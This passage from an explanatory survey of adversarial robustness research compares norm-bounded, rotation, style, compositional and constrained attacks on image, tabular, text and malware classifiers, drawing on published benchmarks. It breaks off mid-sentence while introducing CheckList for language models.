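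Average accuracy can hide failures concentrated on a few inputs. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) instead seek robustness to most perturbations of each input. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 models, reports both average accuracy and how many inputs meet this per-input standard. Under uniform noise of up to 0.03 per value, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 averaged 97.64% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly without noise. For about 5% of those images, however, it was wrong on more than a tenth of the noise draws.

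### Attackers do not draw at random

AutoAttack reduced the same ResNet-18's accuracy to 0%. An attacker with access to the network doesn't need to rely on luck, and one without access can keep trying. If a random misspelling gets past a spam filter one time in 1,000, a spammer who tries 1,000 misspellings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The spammer can then send that version to everyone, and every copy will get past the filter until someone updates it.

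Training against random noise does little to stop such an attacker. In *PRBench*, ResNet-18 trained on uniform noise also scored 0% under AutoAttack. A version trained with Robey and colleagues' method, which concentrates on the random draws with the highest loss, scored 33% under 20-step PGD but 0% under AutoAttack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that earlier methods based on such risk measures had difficulty maintaining adversarial robustness. Adversarial training, by contrast, improved robustness to both attacks and random noise, and *PRBench* concludes that models trained this way generally become robust to random noise as well.

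"Free" ignores the loss of clean accuracy, because the benchmark's noise scores leave out images that the network gets wrong from the start. Multiplying each noise score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the noise:

| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
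| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

Adversarial training gives the worst result of the three when the noise is mild and there is no attacker, and the best when the noise is strongest. A developer who wants the lowest failure rate therefore has to know how noisy the inputs will be before choosing how to train.

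## Whether norm-bounded robustness carries over to meaningful changes in images

Adversarial training in a norm ball also makes a network more robust to random noise, but random noise is still a small change to many separate pixels. Rotating a photograph, adding fog or changing its colours moves it far outside the ball. Norm-bounded training might also improve robustness to these changes, and the network with the higher robust accuracy might also do better in fog. The first could be true without the second, since a little norm-bounded training could help every network while further gains inside the ball add nothing outside it.

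### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues first posted their experiments in 2017, and the networks they tested are now mainly of historical interest. They tested each image with 31 rotations between −30 and 30 degrees, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations in all. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest shift was three pixels. They counted an image as correctly classified only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly.

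| Images | Training | Unedited | One random edit | All 775 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, L-infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, L-infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
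| MNIST | Random rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |

On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training raised worst-case accuracy by three points but lowered accuracy on unedited images by twelve. On MNIST it was clearly harmful, because of the shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues allowed only shifts, the ordinary network scored 90% and the adversarially trained one 34%. When they allowed only rotations, the two networks scored 71% and 72%.

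Rotating an image cuts off its corners, which might have removed information the networks needed. Engstrom and colleagues therefore added a black border around each image so that nothing was lost, trained new networks on the bordered images, and repeated the test. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell to 6.6%. When they added L-infinity noise on top of the rotations and shifts, accuracy dropped by roughly the sum of the drops each caused alone. They call robustness to such noise and robustness to rotations and shifts largely "orthogonal".

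Adversarial training works against rotations if it includes rotations. In the "worst of ten" method, the trainer draws ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised worst-case accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%, while the worst-of-ten method raised it to 52.8%. Training on the worst case therefore carried over from noise to rotations much better than robustness to noise did.

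### Gradient search can reverse the ranking

Engstrom and colleagues also used gradients to search for rotations and shifts that cause misclassification, as projected gradient descent does for noise. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the two shifts, and followed it for 200 steps. The table shows accuracy under each search, so lower accuracy means the search found more failures.

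| Network | Gradient search | Worst of ten random edits | All 775 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps did no better than a single random rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, and on MNIST also wide flat stretches. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. Noise has thousands of settings, so the search can usually find a direction that still raises the loss, but a rotation with a shift has only three. That is few enough for a tester to try a fine grid of values instead.

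The choice of search also affects how training methods compare. On MNIST, gradient search puts the L-infinity network slightly ahead of the ordinary one, but grid search shows it is far worse. On CIFAR-10, gradient search makes the L-infinity network look much worse than the ordinary one, although both actually fail on nearly every image.

### Fog, snow and elastic warping

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, found more carry-over. They adversarially trained 48 networks, using eight attacks at various budgets, and tested them against the same eight attacks. For the larger images they used 100 of the ImageNet classes. They call their test suite ImageNet-UA, for "unforeseen attacks", and it contains six attacks that a developer is not supposed to train on:

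- **Fog** adjusts the parameters of a program that draws artificial fog.
- **Snow** adjusts the brightness and direction of snowflakes.
- **Elastic** moves pixels by small distances that vary smoothly across the image.
- **Gabor** overlays striped patterns.
- **JPEG** changes the numbers that a compressed image file stores.
- **L1** adds noise with a limit on the sum of all the changes.

In each case the attacker searches for the settings that do the most damage. This search, unlike the one for rotations, seems to have converged, since cutting it from 200 steps to 50 made little difference.

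Raw accuracies under different attacks are hard to compare, because one attack may simply be stronger than another. Kang and colleagues therefore divide a network's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieved. For an attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$,

$$\text{score}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy}(A, \varepsilon_k)} .$$

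Against elastic warping, for example, the best accuracies run from 85.9% at the smallest size to 22.5% at the largest, and average 67%. A network that averages half that, 33.5%, scores 50. The overall score is the average over the six unforeseen attacks.

| L-infinity training budget (brightness steps) | Clean accuracy | Score on L-infinity noise | Score on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
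| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

More than half of the gain comes from a budget of a single brightness step, which lowers clean accuracy by only half a point. The score on unforeseen attacks peaks at four steps, the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and falls once the budget exceeds eight. Between budgets of 4 and 16, the score on L-infinity noise rises by 17 points while the score on unforeseen attacks drops by about five, so choosing a network by its L-infinity score alone would favor the one that is less robust to unforeseen attacks.

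Results from L2 training suggest that the general loss of accuracy does not explain that drop. The best L2-trained network scored 50.7 on the unforeseen attacks, with a clean accuracy of 76.8%. Doubling the L2 budget cut clean accuracy to 68.3% but left the score almost unchanged, at 50.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that networks trained with large L-infinity budgets fit that kind of noise and become less robust to other kinds. Training on both norms at once took twice as much computation as L2 training and raised the best score only to 50.9.

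The overall score probably overstates how much robustness carries over to meaningful changes, because it includes L1 noise, which is itself norm-bounded, and the JPEG attack, which adds L-infinity noise to the coefficients in a compressed file. But L2 training also substantially improved the scores for elastic warping, snow and Gabor patterns, which look nothing like L2 noise. Fog was the only attack it did not help much against. The size of the change also matters. One L2-trained network seemed to resist small elastic distortions but not large ones.

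Training without any attacks can also help. AugMix, which mixes randomly edited versions of each training image, raised the score of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. This is well below what adversarial training achieved, but AugMix also slightly improved clean accuracy.

A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* replaced this suite with a larger one containing nineteen attacks that are not norm-bounded, eighteen of them new.

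### Colours and styles

An attacker can also change the style of an image. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, run an image through the first layers of a network to get a stack of feature maps. They multiply each map's average and spread by factors between about 0.67 and 1.5, chosen to cause an error, and leave its spatial pattern unchanged. A second network then turns the maps back into an image, usually with somewhat different colours or sharper outlines. When people saw an original and an altered image side by side, they picked the altered one as realistic 42% of the time; 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

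The CIFAR-10 defence of Mądry and colleagues classified 77.8% of unaltered images correctly in this test, 41.4% under projected gradient descent, and 7.1% under the style attack. Converting the images to feature maps and back lowered accuracy by only half a point without an attack, so it does not explain the drop under the style attack. TRADES, a later form of adversarial training, classified 54.0% correctly under norm-bounded noise and 8.6% under style changes.

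Xu and colleagues then trained networks against different attacks and measured how much training against each attack reduced the success of the others. They describe this part of their work as preliminary.

| Trained on | Norm-bounded noise | Colour and texture changes | Style changes | Hue and saturation shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded noise | 55% | 22% | None | None |
| Colour and texture changes | 38% | 34% | None | None |
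| Style changes | None | None | 27% | 13% |

The attacks fall into two groups, and training against one attack helps only against others in its group. Colour and texture changes belong in the same group as noise, while hue and saturation shifts do not. The colour and texture attacks come from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019), where results differ between the two. The colour attack recolours parts of a photograph using a network trained to colour black-and-white pictures. The changes are large but smooth, because natural colours rarely vary much within an object. The texture attack makes fine-grained changes using the texture of another image.

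Bhattad and colleagues built colour and texture attacks against a ResNet-50, then tested the resulting images on two versions of a larger network, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Four variants of the colour attack fooled the ordinary version on 7% to 17% of images and the adversarially trained version on 10% to 19%. Four variants of the texture attack fooled the ordinary version on 11% to 22% and the adversarially trained version on 2% to 7%. Adversarial training removed most of the weakness to fine texture but none of the weakness to smooth colour. An attacker with direct access to the larger network would have succeeded far more often, so these figures can be used to compare the two versions but not to estimate their robustness.

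### Several edits at once

A real photograph may be tilted, too dark and slightly yellow at once. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combines changes to hue, saturation, brightness and contrast with a rotation. The attack searches for the worst setting of each edit and the worst order to apply them in.

| Training of ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, five edits | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, five edits |
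|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 76.1% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 87.0% | 21.3% | 62.4% | 9.0% |
| Adversarial, combined edits and noise | 82.3% | 66.0% | 60.0% | 38.9% |

L-infinity training appears to have halved the networks' robustness to combined edits. On ImageNet, the gap between the ordinary network and the L-infinity network widened as Hsiung and colleagues added more edits. With hue changes alone, the ordinary network kept 67% of its clean accuracy and the L-infinity network kept 61%. With all five edits, the ordinary network kept 28% and the L-infinity network kept 14%.

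But this attack follows gradients, and each of its five edits has only one parameter. Engstrom and colleagues found nearly the same two-to-one gap between ordinary and L-infinity networks when they searched for rotations by gradient, but the gap disappeared when they tried every combination. Part of the gap here may also be an artefact of gradient search. Testing every combination of eleven values per edit would settle this, and the 161,051 combinations are manageable for a few hundred images.

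When the attacker could add L-infinity noise to the five edits, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 3.7% for the network trained on L-infinity noise and 18.8% for the network trained on combinations. This gives anyone who expects both noise and edits a reason to train on both.

Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading RobustBench models under their attack. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.38 with the ranking under AutoAttack, which they take as evidence that norm-bounded tests are incomplete. But with ten models, a correlation that low is compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one. The rankings under two versions of their own attack, which differ only in how they order the edits, had an even lower correlation of 0.16. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about norm-bounded tests in particular.

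### Predicting one kind of robustness from another

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a much larger comparison, provides the best evidence for carry-over. It tested 706 adversarially trained networks, 187 of them from published work, on corrupted images, on a few newly collected sets of photographs, and against attacks that the networks had not trained on. For most of the changed image sets, a straight-line fit to robust accuracy on the original images explained more than 90% of the variation between networks in robust accuracy on the changed ones. The ranking of networks by norm-bounded robustness therefore usually stays similar when the images change.

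This result is narrow because robust accuracy on the changed images is also norm-bounded. The tester takes a blurred photograph, for example, and adds the worst noise within the usual limit, which does not measure how well the network handles blur alone. Li and colleagues also compared robust accuracy on the original images with plain accuracy on the changed ones, and found no evident relation on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. Plain accuracy on the original images does predict plain accuracy on the changed ones, and adversarial training made that relation more reliable. For images with random Gaussian noise, a straight line accounted for almost none of the variation among ordinary networks, but for about 80% among adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training improving accuracy on corrupted images, as earlier work had found.

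A network can be among the best at classifying corrupted images without being robust to norm-bounded noise. CARD-Deck, which led the RobustBench table for common corruptions, classified 83.5% of the changed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 76.0% for the model with the highest robust accuracy in the study. But norm-bounded noise reduced CARD-Deck's accuracy on the original images to 1.0%.

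Fog and low contrast were among the exceptions to the straight-line rule. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by an average of 30 points in fog and 32 at low contrast, compared with 9 under Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, ten extra points of robust accuracy on clear images came with only about one extra point in fog. The toy classifier that adds up 1,024 pixels with weights of +1 and −1 suggests a reason. Suppose half of the weights are positive and a cat image has a total of 40. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 can lower the total by about 32, so the answer stays "cat". Halving the contrast halves the total to 20, which is still enough for the classifier to recognise the cat without an attack, but not enough to withstand the same attacker.

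Attacks of other kinds test carry-over more directly. Robust accuracy at the usual budget predicted robustness to larger budgets and other norms fairly well. It also predicted robustness to ReColor, which slightly changes an image's colours. For CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity training, however, it had almost no relation to robustness against StAdv, which bends the image smoothly, or LPA, which limits how much the image changes according to a neural network's internal features. If the current trend continued, even a network with perfect robust accuracy at the usual budget would average only 52% accuracy against the six unfamiliar attacks in the study.

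Li and colleagues also report results for individual training methods on CIFAR-10. The last column averages over four attacks: ReColor, StAdv, LPA and PPGD. Like LPA, PPGD limits how much an image's features in a neural network can change.

| Training | Usual L-infinity noise | Other norm-bounded noise | Four other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, for corruptions | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity noise | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
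| ReColor | 8.5% | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| StAdv | 0.1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Combined edits (Hsiung and colleagues) | 38.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Neural-network distance | 28.6% | 33.1% | 48.4% |

The networks differ in design as well as training, so small differences in their results are weak evidence about the training. L-infinity training carries over poorly to the four other attacks, and training on meaningful changes does no better. The networks trained on ReColor and StAdv did worse on average than the L-infinity network, even though each had trained on one of the four attacks. Training with a distance measure computed by a neural network did best, but two of the four attacks use such a measure, and the resulting classifier's accuracy on clean images was only 71.6%.

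### Newer networks

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern inside the network. They recorded how a given change to the input disturbed one of the network's layers. They then added to that layer random noise that varied in the same way, and retrained the later layers on unaltered images. With noise modelled on motion blur, accuracy on strongly blurred pictures of clothing rose from 30% to 64%.

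Noise modelled on one gradient-based attack protected about equally well against the others, but noise modelled on one natural change, such as blur, usually gave little or no protection against the others. Modelling the noise on the disturbance caused by Gaussian noise protected against gradient-based attacks about as well as modelling it on the attacks themselves. Snow and impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, helped somewhat against these attacks, and most other natural changes hardly helped. Norm-bounded attacks thus seem to disturb a network much as random noise does, while blurs and distortions each seem to disturb it differently. Preble and colleagues used a small convolutional network and found similar results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

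None of these experiments tested a current vision-language model, which learns from far more images, and more varied ones, than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet contain. Such a model may well have been trained on enough tilted and foggy photographs to handle ordinary examples, but the extra data may help less against worst-case edits. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, training on about a billion images raised a large network's score on unforeseen attacks only from 13.4 to 19.0. That network dates from before 2020, so whether the old pattern holds for today's largest models is unknown.

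### Fine detail and coarse layout

Training on norm-bounded perturbations helps most against changes that resemble fine noise: perturbations bounded in other norms, random noise, altered textures and slight colour shifts. It helps somewhat against snow and small elastic distortions, and little or not at all against fog, large smooth colour changes and rotations.

Suppose a network can use two clues. One is the difference in average brightness between the left and right halves of the image, typically 0.3. The other is the difference between the odd and even columns of pixels, typically only 0.02 because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 can brighten one set of pixels and darken the other, which changes either difference by up to 0.062. That is enough to reverse the fine clue (the columns) but not the coarse one (the halves), so adversarial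 training teaches the network to rely on coarse clues.

A network that relies on the difference between the left and right halves of an image is robust to changes that affect only fine detail. But fog that is thicker on one side can change that difference by 0.3, and a rotation moves parts of the object from one half to the other. Training with small noise does not expose the network to either kind of change. Small elastic distortions mostly displace fine detail, which would explain why they fall in between.

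This explanation also makes sense of an apparent conflict between the two largest studies. Kang and colleagues compared networks given norm-bounded training with one that had none, and found that the training helps against elastic warping. Li and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with each other, and found that robust accuracy hardly predicts resistance to StAdv, a similar attack. If a small budget is enough to make a network drop its most fragile clues, training with such a budget brings most of the benefit, and further gains in norm-bounded robustness add little. This does not explain why L-infinity training made the MNIST network so much worse at handling shifts, and Engstrom and colleagues do not explain it either.

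## Tables, text and software, where a norm has no natural meaning

Any grid of brightness values is an image, even if it looks strange. But many small changes to the numbers that represent a loan application, a sentence or a computer program produce something that could not exist, and how a classifier labels it hardly matters. A tester in these domains therefore has to decide which changes are possible before testing whether the classifier is robust to them.

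### Why the ball fits badly

The columns of a table have different units. A change of 1 may mean one dollar of income, one year of age or a switch from "no" to "yes", so the norm of a change depends on how the tester scales the columns. Testers often divide each column by its standard deviation. This makes the numbers comparable, but it doesn't make age as easy to change by half a standard deviation as income.

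Some columns in a table can't be changed, and some can only be changed along with others. A borrower can ask for a smaller loan but can't edit the credit bureau's records. A table for detecting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) may list the bytes sent, the number of connections and the bytes per connection, so changing any one of these requires changing at least one of the others.

Norm-bounded noise also suits categories poorly. Tables for machine learning usually store a category as zeros with a single 1, using one column for each possible value, such as "36 months" and "60 months". Noise of size 0.1 can turn a 36-month loan into one that is 0.9 "36 months" and 0.1 "60 months".

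Text has no small steps between one word and the next, so the tester has to decide which words count as close. Changing one byte can stop a program from running, while adding thousands of bytes of code that never executes does not change its behaviour.

### A loan that doesn't add up

Lending Club, an American online lender, published a large table of its loans that researchers now use to test credit classifiers. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, list ten rules that connect its columns. One gives the monthly instalment $I$ for a loan of amount $L$ at a monthly interest rate $R$ over $T$ months:

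$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

Take a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. The formula gives an instalment of $332.14. Suppose that the standard deviations in the table are $8,000 for the amount and $250 for the instalment, and compare two changes:

| | Original | Instalment lowered by $5 | Amount raised by $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Term | 36 months | 36 months | 36 months |
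| Instalment | $332.14 | $327.14 | $398.57 |
| Largest change, in standard deviations | – | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Obeys the formula | Yes | No | Yes |

An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows the first change and excludes the second. But the first change produces a record that doesn't match any loan at these terms, and a lender that computes the instalment itself would never see it. The second change occurs when someone asks to borrow slightly more. The XA-L0 penalty of Kuriabov and colleagues would not help here, since it adds nothing when only one column changes.

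This case is simple to fix. The search may change the amount, but it has to recompute the instalment from the formula after every step.

### Changing the features or changing the object

Recomputing the instalment is a constrained feature-space attack. The attacker edits the list of numbers that the classifier receives, but only in ways that satisfy written rules. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a problem-space attack, in which the attacker edits the real object, such as a program or a PDF file, and the system extracts the numbers as usual.

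Let $z$ be the object, $\varphi$ the procedure that turns it into numbers and $T$ a sequence of edits. The attacker needs $f(\varphi(T(z)))$ to be the wrong class. Pierazzi and colleagues require the designer of such an attack to state four things:

- which edits the attacker can make, for example only adding code;
- what has to stay the same, such as the malicious function of the program, and which tests check it;
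- what makes the result plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which routine processing it has to survive, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

$\varphi$ usually can't be inverted, so an attacker who finds a good change $\delta$ in feature space can't directly compute an edit that produces it. An attacker who adds a function call to a program must also add valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on, and these additions change other features. The result is $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ is what Pierazzi and colleagues call the side-effect features, which may help or spoil the attack.

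Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack that obeys the rules also exists. The converse holds only if the attacker can make edits that produce every permitted change to the features, as someone editing an image file can. A tester who finds a feature-space attack therefore still has to check whether edits to a real object can produce it. Proving that no feature-space attack exists would also rule out problem-space attacks, provided that every real object satisfies the rules.

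One program for evading an Android malware detector took working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones, without removing any of the malicious apps' original code. It took a few minutes on average to produce an app that evaded the detector, and it also worked against a version that the detector's designers had hardened against evasion.

### Training on examples that could not exist

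Realistic attacks are slow to design and run, so it would help developers if training on unrealistic examples, which are quick to generate, also protected against real attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* by training text, botnet and malware classifiers on unrealistic examples, then testing each against a realistic attack from the same domain.

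For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which changes letters and turns "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The main realistic attack was TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms and produces "faintly executed comedy". A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87% of the successful DeepWordBug examples and 7% of TextFooler's. For botnet detection, the researchers trained on examples generated by projected gradient descent (PGD) and tested with FENCE, which adjusts related columns together so that the traffic stays possible. For malware detection, they tested with AIMED, which edits Windows programs and runs each one in an isolated environment to check that it still works.

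The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack:

| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
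| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnets, the unrealistic examples, which all broke the rules of network traffic, worked as well as the realistic ones and did less harm to ordinary performance. On Virut, a standard measure of how well the classifier separates the two classes fell from 80.0 to 78.8 with unrealistic examples (PGD) and to 71.9 with realistic ones (FENCE). For text, unrealistic examples gave between an eighth and about a third of the gain from realistic ones, and for malware they gave almost no gain.

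Dyrmishi and colleagues quadrupled the number of unrealistic training examples for text and malware, but accuracy under realistic attacks did not come close to what training on realistic examples had achieved.

Realistic examples took longer to generate than unrealistic ones, but the difference varied widely. Realistic text examples took 3.8 to 4.7 times as long, and realistic botnet examples took 7.9 times as long. AIMED took 45.3 seconds per example, 22,650 times as long as PGD, which took 0.002 seconds. At that rate, generating the 1,500 examples used for retraining takes about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD.

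The malware experiment also tested a compromise, a genetic algorithm called MoEvA2 that searches for feature changes within written rules. All its examples obeyed the rules, and each took 36 seconds to generate, nearly as long as an AIMED example. Training on them left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below the original classifier's, so obeying the known rules was not enough to make the examples useful for training.

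### Direction and distance

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by where the attacks move an input. They measure direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the realistic and unrealistic attacks push an input the same way and 0 if they push at right angles. For distance they define "aggressiveness":

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\text{distance from the input to its altered version}}{\text{distance from the input to the nearest real example of the target class}}.$$

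A value of 1 means that the attack moved a malicious program, say, as far as the nearest harmless program that the classifier recognises.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet, Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
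| Botnet, Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware row fits the account well. AIMED moves programs in a different direction and much further, so a classifier trained on tiny PGD changes has never seen anything like its examples. (The average of 42 may owe a lot to a few extreme files. The paper lists a standard deviation of 629 beside MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02, which is arithmetically impossible for this many files and probably belongs to AIMED.)

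Direction and distance do not explain why training worked completely for botnets and only partly for text, since the cosines are about the same and the distances match better for text. Dyrmishi and colleagues observed that TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so training on DeepWordBug's examples left part of that range uncovered. They also found that both botnet attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. If evading the classifier depends mostly on one feature, training on any attack that finds that feature will make the classifier harder to evade by changing it.

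The text cosines may be less informative than they look, because the researchers measured them in the classifier's last hidden layer, where any successful attack has to move the input towards the other class. The three domains also used different classifiers and training schedules, and the PGD malware examples came from a neural network used in place of the random forest under test. With only three domains, the account is a plausible hypothesis that a developer can check with little effort on a small batch of realistic examples.

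### Rules inside the search or after it

A tester who has written down the rules can either use them to filter the results of an ordinary attack or build them into the search, and the difference between the two is very large.

Simonetto and colleagues built these rules into the attack by turning each one into a penalty that is zero when a record satisfies it. A rule that $a$ must equal $b$ becomes $|a - b|$, so the loan with the lowered instalment has a penalty of 5 before any rescaling. On the Lending Club data, plain PGD made a neural network misclassify 22% of rejected applications, but none of the altered records was valid. MoEvA2, which treats the penalties as one of its objectives, found valid records that the network misclassified for 97.5% of the applications. On botnet traffic, the rates of valid misclassified records were 0% for PGD and 100% for MoEvA2.

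Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, compared the two approaches on the same network and loans, with the same budget of 0.1. Filtering the results of an ordinary attack left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the prediction. A search that recomputed dependent fields as it went, and left alone the fields that borrowers don't control, found an average of 2,832.3. Relying on filtering alone would therefore have made the classifier look nearly immune.

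In the online payments results, forcing records to be valid increased the number of usable attacks, but then freezing the columns outside the attacker's control suppressed them. An attacker may be unable to produce a record even if it is valid.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a public leaderboard for constrained attacks, similar to RobustBench for images. It covers five tasks: credit scoring, botnets, phishing addresses, malware and survival in intensive care. It tests more than 200 models with an attack that combines a gradient search with MoEvA2. On the credit-scoring task, five ordinarily trained networks had clean accuracies between 66% and 70%, but robust accuracies of 0%, 0.4%, 2.4%, 7.9% and 53.6%. Adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of the network at 7.9% to 70.3% without lowering its clean accuracy, but it reduced the clean accuracy of two others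 to 15.6% and 0%.

For ordinarily trained models, robustness to attacks that ignore the rules had no relation to robustness to attacks that follow them. So a tester choosing a model can't rely on norm-bounded attacks that ignore the rules, even though they are easier to run.

The benchmark counts an invalid altered record as a failed attack, so a weak search raises the score. This may matter for malware, where every network scored at least 93% without any special training. The malware table has 24,222 columns, and each rule involves most of them. Simonetto and colleagues had earlier found valid altered records that fooled a random forest for 39% of malware samples, so such failures exist for at least some classifiers.

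### Security classifiers in 2026

Recent studies of security classifiers show how much a robustness score can depend on the choice of attack. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested an intrusion detector with 99.74% accuracy on network traffic. An attack designed for images changed the detector's prediction on 82% of 1,000 records, but it wrote values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. A version that repaired the categories after the attack changed 43% of predictions. An attack designed for tables changed 89% and took 0.17 seconds for all 1,000 records.

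Silva and colleagues combine such results into a score from 0 to 100, after discounting unrealistic records. The detector scored 83 against the image attacks, with a worst case of 73. It scored 65 against the constrained attacks and the method made for tables, with a worst case of 13. They warn that a tester who uses unsuitable attacks and then discounts them may wrongly judge a model to be robust. Even the 73 partly reflects unrealistic records, because the discount applies to only two of the score's three parts, and the third counts the loss of accuracy on those records in full.

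The figure of 13 also deserves some caution. The tool checks that each record has exactly one protocol and one connection state, but not whether the two are compatible or whether an intruder could switch protocols, since an attack that depends on one protocol may not work over another. Silva and colleagues leave rules that relate one column to another for future work.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that measured robustness depended even more on the search method. They averaged a classifier's accuracy over L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. On phishing data, a classifier made of many decision trees scored 0.98 under an attack that estimates a gradient by nudging each feature slightly, and 0.36 under one that tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. The gradient estimate is usually zero because a tree's output doesn't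 change until a feature crosses a threshold.

Neither score is very informative about phishing, because many features of a web address take only two or three values. If half the addresses have a property, its standard deviation is 0.5, so the full budget of 0.3 standard deviations moves a 0 to 0.15, a value no address can have. In an earlier study, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that attackers may not be able to change features independently, but call their ball a realistic upper bound on what attackers can do. That would be true only if every real attack stayed within 0.3 standard deviations, and a phisher can exceed that limit by registering a shorter address.

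### CheckList for language

For text, testers have mostly written rules about what an edit should do to the answer. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this into a procedure called CheckList. The tester lists abilities that a language model needs, such as coping with negation or names, and writes tests of three types for each:

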